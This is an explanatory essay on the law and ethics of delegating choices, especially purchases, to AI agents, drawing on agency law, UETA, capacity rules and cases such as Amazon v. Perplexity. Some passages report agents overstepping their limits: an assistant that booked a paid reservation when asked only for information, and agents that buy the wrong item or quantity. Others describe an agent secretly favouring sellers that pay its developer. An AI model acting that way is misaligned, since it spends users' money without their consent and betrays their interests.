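# Can people validly delegate decisions to AI, and who lacks the capacity to do so?

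## What is delegation, and what makes it valid?

Delegation means giving someone else the power to make a choice that is one's own. A traveler who tells a friend to book whatever hotel seems best has delegated the choice of hotel, while one who asks which hotel the friend likes has only asked for advice. A delegation is legally valid when the recipient's choices count as the delegator's own, so the traveler has to pay for the room the friend books. It is morally valid when the recipient does not wrong the delegator by acting on it. A delegation that is valid in one sense is usually valid in the other.

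The law of agency governs cases where one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) start from the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Under that definition, agency arises when the principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent is then a fiduciary, legally bound to put the principal's interests first.

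What an agent may do depends on its authority. Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent, including power the principal didn't put into words. Riedl and Desai give the example of a document that has to go by overnight mail. If the principal names no carrier, the agent may pick any reasonable one. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to cover the other $50. Apparent authority is the power that outsiders reasonably believe an agent has because of something the principal said or did. It can bind a principal who never gave the agent that power.

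An AI agent is software that plans and carries out tasks for a user. The term "agent" comes from computer science here and does not make the software an agent in law. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent consents to the role and can face financial or criminal penalties for abusing it, while software does not consent and cannot be penalized. Whether courts could still treat an AI agent as a legal agent is unsettled.

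Some computer scientists have moved toward the lawyers' idea. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation is more than splitting a job into parts, because authority, responsibility and accountability have to move with the task. This fits a program less well than it fits an employee with a company card, who can be fired or imprisoned for misusing it. A user can give an AI agent the power to spend, but any accountability has to rest with people and companies, who may well disagree about how to share it.

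### Four things that "letting the AI decide" can mean

Suppose a man wants a new television. He might use a tool, such as a filter on a shop's website that hides every set over $600. He chooses the criterion and the software applies it. He might take advice by asking a chatbot which set suits a bright room and weighing its reasons against what he knows of his living room. He might defer to the chatbot because he knows nothing about televisions, and decide beforehand to buy whatever it names. He is then no longer weighing reasons, though he still places the order himself. Or he might give an AI agent the power to choose and buy the television for him, in which case he may not know which one it bought until it arrives.

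Only the last of these is delegation. In the other cases, nothing happens unless the man acts. Riedl and Desai emphasize this difference. They say a chatbot's text can do harm, but a human has to interpret it and act on it, which reduces the harm. An agent that can pay, send or sign can do harm without that human step.

It is easy to slip from one of these to another. In the opinion piece *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026), who heads an AI governance organization, retells the case of Jason Yeh, an investor who asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and Yeh got a $200 cancellation fee. He had asked for information, but the software used a power he had not given it.

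A user can also keep the power to act but leave the choices to software, though this gets less attention. Someone who taps "approve" on every purchase without looking has in effect done this, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of how much the user still decides. A shopper who tells an agent to buy one exact model, at one price, the minute a sale opens has handed over the power to act but little of the choice, which makes the agent closer to a messenger.

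Whether a delegation is valid matters more when the act can't be undone. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how to delegate it. They count drafting an email as reversible, but not sending it or executing a trade. Vogel makes the same point about private life, noting that a shop may refund a mistaken purchase but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure.

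### What AI agents do for people in late 2026

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026, for people aged 18 and over. Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It passed 10 million users within about six weeks of its launch in the US and Canada. Roughly a quarter of them shopped through it, and their orders averaged about $200, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026).

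On November 13, OpenAI gave its agents a way to pay, called ChatGPT Wallet. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), but the wallet is open at first only to American Pro subscribers aged 18 and over. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. Meta also requires a separate approval for each purchase, even when the user has already connected the store and saved a card, as GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains.

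The best-known products mostly ask before buying, but that may soon change. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. Walmart already lets customers set a spending limit for Muse, according to KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*.

For now, people take a good deal of shopping advice from AI but delegate very little to it. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend (cited in Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). In another survey, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Agents completed 0.4% of e-commerce transactions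 worldwide, according to 凤凰网. The payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). It had processed $40 billion in payments over the same days a year earlier.

These figures don't cleanly measure what people want. 凤凰网 also cites a test of 200 websites in which about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let AI assistants complete a purchase. JPMorgan Chase and Schwab are also blocking outside agents, which limits how far an agent can manage people's money.

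Users also have reason to hesitate. Visa had 22 AI agents make 15 shopping trips each, without real money, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. In 54% of the failed runs, or nearly a quarter of all runs, the model settled on a purchase anyway, according to 凤凰网. An approval screen gives users a chance to catch such a mistake before the purchase, while those who have told the agent not to ask find out only afterward.

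### Five conditions

A delegation can go wrong in several places, and it helps to keep them apart. To be valid it has to meet five conditions.

1. The choice belongs to the delegator. A tenant cannot authorize anyone to sell the landlord's apartment, and a person who already acts for someone else usually needs permission to pass the job on. With spending, this comes down to whose money it is, which is less obvious than it sounds for a joint account or a parent's card.
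2. The choice is of a kind that people can delegate. Buying groceries is. Making a will generally is not: in most common-law countries, someone who holds a power of attorney (a document that authorizes one person to act for another) cannot use it to write the maker's will.
3. The delegator has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. Capacity belongs to a decision as well as to a person. Someone may be well able to choose a winter coat and unable to follow the sale of a house. The exact tests differ from place to place.
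4. The consent is informed and free. The delegator knows roughly what power they are giving and what may come of it, and nobody has tricked or forced them into giving it. Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that finds the same item at $425 and at $450 and buys the dearer one, because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A user who knows nothing of such deals has not agreed to much.
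5. The recipient is one that can receive the power. A competent adult can. A thermostat cannot, however many choices about the heating its owner leaves to it. AI agents fall somewhere between the two, and where exactly is in dispute.

The conditions overlap a little. A person who cannot understand a decision cannot give informed consent to it, but a swindler can also prevent informed consent by deceiving someone with full capacity.

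If software cannot legally receive power, a delegation to it is invalid, but the purchases it makes may still bind the user. A court might treat the software as a tool and hold that the user bought everything personally. The user could then be more firmly bound than by a human agent, since there would be no agent whose authority the user could dispute.

### Void and voidable

A legally defective act can be void or voidable. A void act has no legal effect, even if nobody cancels it. In much of the United States, a contract is void if the person who signs it already has a court-appointed guardian managing their property because they lack capacity. A voidable act has effect until the protected person cancels it. The standard case is a contract with a minor. A 16-year-old who buys a used car can generally cancel ("disaffirm") the contract and ask for the money back, but the seller can't cancel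 on the ground that the buyer was 16. The rule is meant to let minors keep good bargains and escape bad ones.

Any adult can ordinarily revoke an agent's authority, which stops future purchases but leaves past ones in place, whereas disaffirming undoes a deal already made. If an AI agent has been shopping for six months, the difference could be thousands of dollars.

The grant of power to the agent and each purchase the agent then makes are also judged separately, and a flaw in the grant does not necessarily invalidate every purchase. A shop that had good reason to think the agent had permission may have a claim even if the permission was defective.

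### Where law and morals come apart

A delegation can be legally binding and still be morally defective. Suppose a man installs a shopping agent and taps "agree" without opening the terms, which allow the agent to favor sellers who pay its developer. American courts commonly enforce terms that people had fair notice of and a fair chance to read, even if they didn't read them, so he may well be bound. But he didn't know he was agreeing to pay more than he needed to, and the developer could guess that, so his tap is hardly proof that the developer treated him fairly.

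The reverse can also happen. A clear-headed woman tells her sister, "If my mind goes, run my bank account for me," and the sister promises to. Some years later the woman loses capacity, and her sister pays the bills just as she wanted. Morally this looks like a sound delegation, but in law it has probably failed, because spoken authority ordinarily ends when the principal loses capacity. A durable power of attorney would have survived, but it has to be in writing and they never made one, so the bank can properly turn the sister away.

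Shops and banks deal with strangers and cannot tell what each one understands or wants, so the law lets them rely on things they can check, such as a date of birth, a signature or a click. Whether a delegation is morally good depends on what the person understood and wanted. If the law followed understanding more closely, it would reach a kinder result in the sisters' case, but it would also help any relative who falsely told a bank that a promise had been made.

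### Three users with the same request

Suppose three people each ask an AI agent, in the same words, to manage their spending and make purchases without checking with them first.

A healthy woman of 40 who works night shifts is tired of reordering detergent and wants an AI agent to buy it for her. The money is hers and nobody doubts her capacity. It is less clear how much she knows about such agents, including how often they buy the wrong thing and whom they might favor. It is also less clear whether the software can take on the power she wants to give it.

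Another is a boy of 15 with wages from a weekend job and a bank card that his mother helped him get. Muse and ChatGPT Wallet are for adults, so he would need a parent's account, a false birth date or a product with weaker age checks. He may well understand the app better than the woman of 40 does, but he is a minor, and the protection that lets him cancel a contract does not depend on how clever he is.

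The third is a woman of 72 who learned eight months ago that she has early dementia. She lives alone. On most days she can talk sensibly about her money, but she has missed two electricity bills and bought the same coat twice. Vogel writes that a personal agent can be transformative for people stretched by a disability, and this woman may have more to gain from one than either of the others. In a year or two, she may also be unable to check what the agent is buying or to remember that she can switch it off. If nobody steps in, the agent will then still be following an instruction she gives on a good day this week.

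## Can an AI system be a person's agent in law, and is the person bound by what it does?

An AI agent is almost certainly not an agent in law in the United States today. Its user will usually still have to pay for what it buys, because courts and statutes tend to treat the software as a tool and its purchases as the user's own.

This matters to all three people who want an AI to spend their money without asking, because someone who uses a tool usually cannot get out of a purchase by showing that the tool exceeded its authority.

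### What the definition of agency requires

The Restatement's definition of agency, in section 1.01, requires two persons, the assent of both, control by the principal and loyalty from the agent.

"Person" includes companies here. An agent doesn't have to be human, but it must be capable of holding legal rights and duties. A 2006 comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement says that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent, and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the comment qualifies this with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support, though other scholars had already argued the opposite. No program could plan and book a holiday in 2006, but greater capability does not make software a legal person. Legislatures decide what counts as a legal person, as they did with companies,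 and lawmakers in some American states have moved to rule out personhood for AI.

Software also cannot agree to anything. An AI agent may reply that it is happy to help, but it takes on no obligation that anyone could enforce against it. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) conclude that agency law therefore cannot explain the basis of the relationship between a user and a program. The user does have a contract with the company behind the program, and Desai and Riedl expect its terms to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms generally do.

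An AI company, unlike its software, could in principle consent to be its users' agent, as travel agencies do. If it promised to act for its users and be loyal to them, the ordinary law of agency would apply to the company. But providers have reason to avoid this role. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists contract terms that disclaim responsibility for purchases as one way providers manage their risk.

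Software comes closest to meeting the definition on control, since a user can give it instructions and switch it off. But the user often shares control with the provider, whose servers may compute each step the agent takes. The Restatement's drafters also assumed that the principal remains able to judge the agent's work, give new instructions and end the arrangement. The woman with early dementia may lose that ability while the software is still running.

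A human agent's duty of loyalty saves the principal from having to list everything the agent must not do. A disloyal agent can lose pay already earned and owe punitive damages, but nobody can collect damages from a program. Although a program cannot profit at the user's expense, its developer can. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a developer can use settings the user never sees to make a shopping agent favor retailers that share revenue with the developer.

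### A tool, and nobody's agent

Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter (in effect the lead drafter) of the Restatement (Third), argues for treating AI as a tool in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). She describes agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and says it is the agent of neither. In her view, how independently the software works makes no legal difference, so a user who leaves a shopping program running for a month is in the same legal position as one who watches every click. Mik (2026) reviews the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* and largely agrees with it.

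DeMott worries that because the software is called an agent, people will pick out the parts of agency law they like and forget the rules that come with them, such as imputed knowledge. Under that rule, a principal generally counts as knowing what the agent knows, if it matters to the agent's job. Suppose an AI agent reads 400 web pages while looking for a space heater, and one of them mentions a safety recall. If the software were legally the buyer's agent, she might count as having known about the recall, though she never saw the page.

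DeMott does see some use in such a rule, because it could simplify lawsuits over opaque systems if nobody had to prove what the company behind the system knew. Mik is warier, because the rule was made for human knowledge, and it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows" from the numbers inside it.

The two disagree more directly about apparent authority. DeMott thinks the doctrine could still help when someone uses a tool to deal with other people. A customer cannot tell what instructions the tool had or whether it was working properly, so a court could hold the business to what the tool appeared to be allowed to do. Mik likes the result but doubts that courts need the doctrine to reach it. If the AI is a tool, the business that used it is already liable. Besides, apparent authority makes sense only where the customer believes that one party is acting for another. Mik doubts that someone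 dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website would distinguish the bot from Amazon.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024, supports this. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers, and the chatbot wrongly indicated that a passenger could claim the discount after buying the ticket. Air Canada refused to give him the discount. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives," as Desai and Riedl recount. The tribunal rejected the argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt about C$800 for negligent misrepresentation (roughly, careless false information that someone reasonably relies on), so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be an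 agent.

Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's ruling, and this one concerned a company's bot rather than a consumer's. When an airline answers questions through a bot on its own site, the airline is plainly the one answering. But when a shopper uses a bot to buy from someone else's shop, the shop may see only an order from the shopper's account and never learn that software placed it. Mik's objection is even stronger in that case. It would be somewhat weaker if AI agents came to identify themselves to shops, because a shop would then know that something was acting for the customer.

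### Borrowing from agency law

Other scholars make more use of agency law without claiming that it applies to AI. Kolt uses it only as "an analytic lens" and sets aside whether it legally covers AI, so he does not directly challenge DeMott, even though he describes AI agents as actors rather than mere tools.

Comparing AI agents with human agents is useful when instructions leave a lot unsaid. Kolt's example is a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months. The user has not said whether any website will do, how often the agent should report back, or whether it may pass some of the work to another agent. Principals and human agents have long dealt with gaps like these, and Kolt draws on their experience to identify what can go wrong. The agent may have information the user lacks, overstep its authority, serve someone else's interests,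 or pass the job to another agent.

Kolt is less hopeful about the remedies. An employer can pay a human agent a bonus, check the work occasionally, and sue if necessary. A bonus may not motivate an AI agent, which may also work too fast for anyone to check and cannot be punished in any familiar way. He concludes that AI agents need their own legal and technical measures, including ways for outsiders to see what agents are doing and rules that divide liability among the people who build, run and use them.

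Desai and Riedl are more confident that engineers can do much of this work. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask how to build software that does both. For example, if a human agent makes a deal without revealing that there is a principal, the law makes the agent a party to the contract. This gives the agent a reason to disclose the principal, but the incentive doesn't always work. Developers could instead build software that has to tell the seller whom it is buying for and how much it may spend. They can also limit what an agent does through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests, by accepting some requests and refusing others. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and want developers to train it into AI agents.

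All this could well prevent many bad purchases. But it doesn't settle who pays for the ones that still happen, which matters because a shop with an unpaid bill has to know whom to sue.

A few scholars, whom Kolt cites in a footnote, do disagree with DeMott. John Fischer argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if someone uses it like one. Matthew Scherer has pointed out that agency law already expects agents to use their own judgment and sometimes to disobey. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggested that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

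Simon Chesterman objects to the sliding scale because agency law stops helping just when software becomes hardest to control. A principal is not bound by a contract that the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority to make. This is tolerable with a human agent, since an agent who claims more authority than they have is generally liable to the person they misled. But a program has no assets, so the seller would bear the loss, and the user's defense would get stronger the further the program strayed from its instructions. This is a good reason to start from the tool view, though that view can be hard on the user, as the case of the hundred mugs below shows.

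### Rules that bind the user without an agent

American law had a version of the tool view long before AI shopping agents existed. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Despite the word "agent," the drafters called it a tool in their official comments and reasoned that people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use, because a tool has no will of its own. They also foresaw software that could learn and rewrite its own instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition if such software arrived.

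Section 14, as reproduced in Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, allows electronic agents to form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A person and a program can also form one. Under Section 9, an electronic record counts as a person's if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent. One of their examples is a business computer that orders more goods when stock runs low. An AI agent that reorders detergent for a household does much the same thing, with more freedom to choose.

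New York has its own statute on electronic records, and the federal E-SIGN Act also applies there. The Act bars anyone from refusing to honor a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Other law determines when the action is attributable, which is the hardest question.

Under these statutes, a contract can't be challenged merely because no human reviewed it. Other objections, such as fraud or a party's age, still apply. The 15-year-old has the same right to cancel a contract his AI agent makes for him as one he makes himself.

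UETA's drafters had mostly rule-following programs in mind. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that expressly covers unpredictable programs too. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties to a contract may agree on how to attribute automated actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose," and that person cannot disown it solely because the outcome was unexpected. The Model Law's drafters left out the word "autonomous" to avoid implying that such systems have an independent will, according to UNCITRAL's *Guide to Enactment*.

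Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits this. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This would help a buyer whose software did something bizarre only if the seller had reason to know the buyer didn't expect it.

English law reaches a similar result, mostly through ordinary contract rules. In *Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. The owner therefore has a contract with a customer whom no employee ever saw. The Law Commission of England and Wales concluded in 2021 that existing law was also adequate for contracts that computer programs form between themselves.

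The answer is less clear when a program does something its user never imagined. The best-known case comes from Singapore, whose contract law stays close to England's. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, after a technical failure on a cryptocurrency exchange in 2017, trading programs made deals at around 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and the seller sued. In 2020 most of the judges on Singapore's Court of Appeal asked whether the programmer who had written the seller's software knew of the mistake. They found no such knowledge, and the seller won. This approach suited programs that always respond to the same input in the same way, but it is less promising for a language model, whose developers cannot predict what it will buy.

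European Union law requires member countries to allow electronic contracts but largely leaves each country to decide who is bound by them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms that businesses could put in their own contracts. The European Law Institute, which has been developing the terms, had not adopted the draft when it was produced in May, and it covers only dealings between businesses. For consumers, a general European rule is more useful. It generally gives them 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, and Britain has kept the same rule.

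### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important American ruling so far on who acts when an AI agent acts came from a hacking dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead, and chose not to use a label that would have identified the AI agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon, which launched its own AI agents in 2025, sued that November.

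Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against breaking into computers, and a similar California statute. To win under the federal law, it had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had accessed its computers without authorization. Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

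On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. As JOLT Digest explains, she sharply distinguished a user's consent from the platform's. Amazon's customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had not agreed to that access. The court of appeals paused the order before it had much effect.

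On August 4, three judges of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person. In the court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The remaining question was whose tool it was when it entered Amazon's store.

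Amazon argued that the Assistant worked on its own and that Perplexity's servers sent it instructions, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a Safari browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout, and argued that any intent behind the Assistant's actions was the user's.

The judges looked at how the data moved. The browser on the user's computer requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. On these facts, Smith wrote, it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed, without discussing the point, that the company accessed Facebook's computers, so that case did not prevent this conclusion.

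Smith was also cautious because the statute is mainly criminal, and courts are supposed to read ambiguity in criminal statutes against liability. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be criminal accomplices for asking the Assistant to shop.

The ruling gives the tool view limited support. The judges decided that Amazon was unlikely to win and sent the case back to Chesney. Smith limited the holding to the meaning of "access" on the facts before the court. He left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so that Perplexity itself gained entry, and whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Nobody in the case was trying to get out of a purchase. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the lawyer McCarthy welcomes the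 ruling as better precedent than what it replaced but notes how narrow it is.

The ruling may also have a downside for users. Perplexity won because, in law, the user was the one who accessed Amazon's store. Eric Goldman, a law professor who adds his own comments to McCarthy's, raises the concern that Amazon might now bring claims against users instead. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service, so a shopper who gives an AI agent permission to shop could break a contract with Amazon by doing so.

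So a user may be free to delegate a choice to an agent but have nowhere to use it. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an account holder has to act by hand. In their economic model, if platforms decide, users and AI companies invest too little in useful agents because a platform could shut them out at any time. If users decide, agents can impose costs and security risks on everyone else. Zhang and Xu favor a middle course in which platforms must admit agents that meet set standards, including that the user has authorized the agent and can revoke its access. Their simulations illustrate the argument but do not estimate what would happen at Amazon, and no court has ordered Amazon to follow a rule like this.

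### One mug or a hundred

Suppose the woman who works night shifts tells her AI agent to buy one blue mug for $12. It orders 100 from an online shop and charges her card $1,200. She doesn't find out until the boxes arrive.

If a human assistant had made the same mistake, the assistant's actual authority would depend on what they could reasonably have believed she wanted. She asked for one mug, so the assistant could not reasonably have believed she wanted a hundred, and had no actual authority to place this order. If she had asked for "enough mugs for the staff party," a hundred might have been reasonable, and she could not have complained later that she had pictured thirty. Software has no beliefs to examine, but a court that wanted to apply the test anyway could ask how a reasonable person would have understood her words, and would get the same answer.

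The assistant could still have bound her through apparent authority if, for example, she had paid for three earlier bulk orders without complaint, giving the shop good reason to think she had authorized this one too. She would then owe the shop $1,200 and could try to recover it from the assistant.

When the AI agent placed the order, the shop probably saw her account, her card and her address. Under DeMott's approach, a court could ask whether she had held the software out to the shop as able to order for her. On Mik's view, the shop saw only a customer, and the question of authority doesn't arise because she used a tool to place an order. The shop has a good claim to payment on either view.

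The outcome could be different if the agent had sent its limits along with the order. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that can tell a shop how far an AI agent's permission extends. A shop that had received a limit of one mug could hardly claim to believe that she had approved a hundred, so sending the limit would protect her better than any private instruction to the agent.

She may also be bound by what she does with the boxes. A principal can ratify an unauthorized act, which means adopting it afterward as if it had been authorized. If she knows what happened and sells the mugs to her colleagues, she has ratified the purchase. Merely signing for a sealed box would not ratify it, because she must know the important facts. She also cannot ratify the purchase of one mug and reject the other 99. But ratification requires that someone acted as her agent or claimed to, so with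 software a court would more likely ask whether she had accepted the goods. She would be wise to leave the mugs in their boxes and write to the shop at once.

Section 10 of UETA lets individuals cancel some mistaken electronic transactions. It covers errors they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. It would apply if she had typed 100 instead of 1 into the shop's automated checkout and the checkout had taken the order without a confirmation page. To cancel, an individual must notify the other side promptly, return the goods or follow reasonable instructions about them, and have received no benefit from them. A seller cannot remove this right in its terms.

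Section 10 applies only when the individual makes the error and the program belongs to another person. Under the drafters' comments, other rules, chiefly the ordinary law of mistake, govern errors made by an electronic agent itself. Here her own software made the error while dealing with the shop, so section 10 probably doesn't help her. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section more broadly, as letting people avoid transactions that shopping agents make for them if they had no opportunity to catch the error, but the wording doesn't seem to support that reading.

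She could argue that the agent belongs to the AI company and is therefore "another person's," but she would still have no error of her own to point to unless she had mistyped the request. Her position would be even worse if she had approved a screen showing 100 mugs and a total of $1,200, as ChatGPT Wallet would have required, because she would have had a chance to correct the order.

Her remaining argument is mistake. In American law, someone who alone made a mistake about a basic assumption of a contract can sometimes cancel it, most often because the other side had reason to know of the mistake. She can't do so if she took on the risk herself, and the shop will argue that she did by letting software order without supervision. Her best evidence is the order itself, because a careful seller might have questioned a hundred identical mugs going to a small apartment for a customer who had never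 bought more than two of anything. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law supports a similar result. If the agent had bought three mugs, the shop would have noticed nothing, and she would probably have had to keep them or rely on its returns policy.

In Paris or London she could most likely skip all this, send the mugs back within 14 days and pay at most the postage. American law gives online shoppers no such general right, although many shops accept returns.

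If the shop keeps the money, she can seek compensation from the AI company. A human assistant who ignored a plain instruction would have to compensate her for the loss, but an AI company will point to the terms she accepted, which may make her responsible for purchases. Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might refuse to enforce terms that put all responsibility on the user as unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. She could also sue in tort, which the Ninth Circuit left open, but she would have few precedents to rely on. When Smith looked for cases on who is responsible for what AI agents do, he found "little to no existing caselaw."

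## Which decisions cannot be handed to anyone else, or not to a machine?

People can delegate most everyday choices, but the law reserves some for a particular person. An American voter cannot have a friend or a program vote in her place. A lawyer can have a paralegal draft a letter but not negotiate a client's claim. A tax official generally cannot leave a ruling to a computer unless a statute allows it.

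Because AI keeps improving, it matters why these limits exist. Good enough software removes the reason for a limit if the worry is that anyone else would probably decide badly, but not if the decision has to come from a particular person. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the limit would still make sense if a program could decide as well as the best human.

### Acts too personal for a delegate

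The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, lets other people make many decisions for adults who lack capacity, from selling a house to having an operation. Section 27 lists decisions that nobody can make for them under the Act, including consent to marriage, to sexual relations and to placing a child for adoption. Section 29 adds voting in elections and referendums. Section 28 excludes the psychiatric treatment of detained patients, but only because another statute governs it.

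When a woman can't decide for herself, the law lets a surrogate decide whether she has heart surgery but not whether she marries. One explanation is that the decision about surgery can't wait, so someone has to make it, whereas the law can leave the decision about marriage unmade.

Adoption is harder, since a child may need a new home even when the birth parent cannot consent. According to *Excluded decisions*, the official notes on these sections, the adoption rules on dispensing with consent then apply, and no attorney or deputy consents in the parent's place. The adoption can go ahead, but the parent is not treated as having agreed to it.

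The Act does not stop adults who have capacity from delegating these things, and other laws sometimes let them. A British voter who will be away on election day can name another eligible voter as a proxy. The voter usually tells the proxy whom to vote for, but the ballot is secret and nobody can check, so the voter can also let the proxy choose. American federal law is stricter. A voter who is blind, disabled or unable to read can choose almost anyone as a helper, but the helper must mark the ballot as the voter directs.

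Some places also allow marriage by proxy. Montana lets both partners marry through stand-ins if one of them lives in the state or is on active duty in the US military. Catholic church law requires the proxy to have a mandate to marry one specific person. If the absent partner withdraws the mandate beforehand, the marriage is invalid even if nobody at the ceremony knew. In both cases the partners have already chosen each other, so the proxy is more like a messenger than a decision-maker.

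In 2018 the researcher César Hidalgo proposed that citizens train software agents to vote on laws for them. The idea has some appeal, because nobody has time to study every bill and citizens already leave that work to politicians. But voters can vote a politician out. If ten million people used one company's program, the company could change the result of a vote with a software update, and they might never find out. That risk would remain even if the program could predict exactly how each person would vote. Accurate prediction is not enough for marriage either. A program might well pick a better husband for a woman than she would pick herself, but she would still have to agree to marry him.

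Oaths are personal for a simpler reason. A witness swears to what she herself believes, and a friend who swore for her could only swear to the friend's own beliefs. She can let a chatbot draft her statement, as long as she reads it before swearing to it and it is true.

English law doesn't let someone with a power of attorney make a will for the person they act for, but a judge can approve one if that person has lost capacity. So the law doesn't require the choice to come from the person whose property it is. The bar on attorneys seems to exist more to stop them from leaving the property to themselves, which would come to light only after the person had died. That reason would be weaker if the delegate were trustworthy enough, whether human or not.

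### Powers that the document has to name

Some powers pass to an attorney only if the power of attorney expressly grants them. Many American states have adopted a model law with this rule. Section 201 of Michigan's version, the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), lists these powers, which include making gifts, creating or revoking a trust, changing who receives money on the maker's death, and controlling the content of the maker's electronic messages. A general grant of authority to do everything the maker could do does not include them. Even with an express power to make gifts, an attorney who isn't the maker's spouse, ancestor or descendant can't give the maker's property to himself unless the document allows it.

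These acts can empty an estate or undo years of planning, and someone who signs a general form may not have thought of them. So the rule is mainly about what the maker agreed to. It would make sense even if every attorney had excellent judgment, because an attorney can't work out from good judgment alone whether the maker wanted to give anything away.

The statute governs only powers of attorney, but app settings raise the same problem. A user who tells an AI agent to "handle my finances" has probably not considered that it might change the beneficiary of her pension. A developer could apply the statute's rule by forbidding the agent from such acts until the user specifically authorizes them.

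### When the delegate passes the job on

Under an old legal maxim, a delegate may not delegate (*delegatus non potest delegare*). If a man asks his sister to choose his apartment because he trusts her taste, she can't pass the choice to her roommate, because he is entitled to the judgment of the person he picked. She can do so only if he gives her permission or custom allows it.

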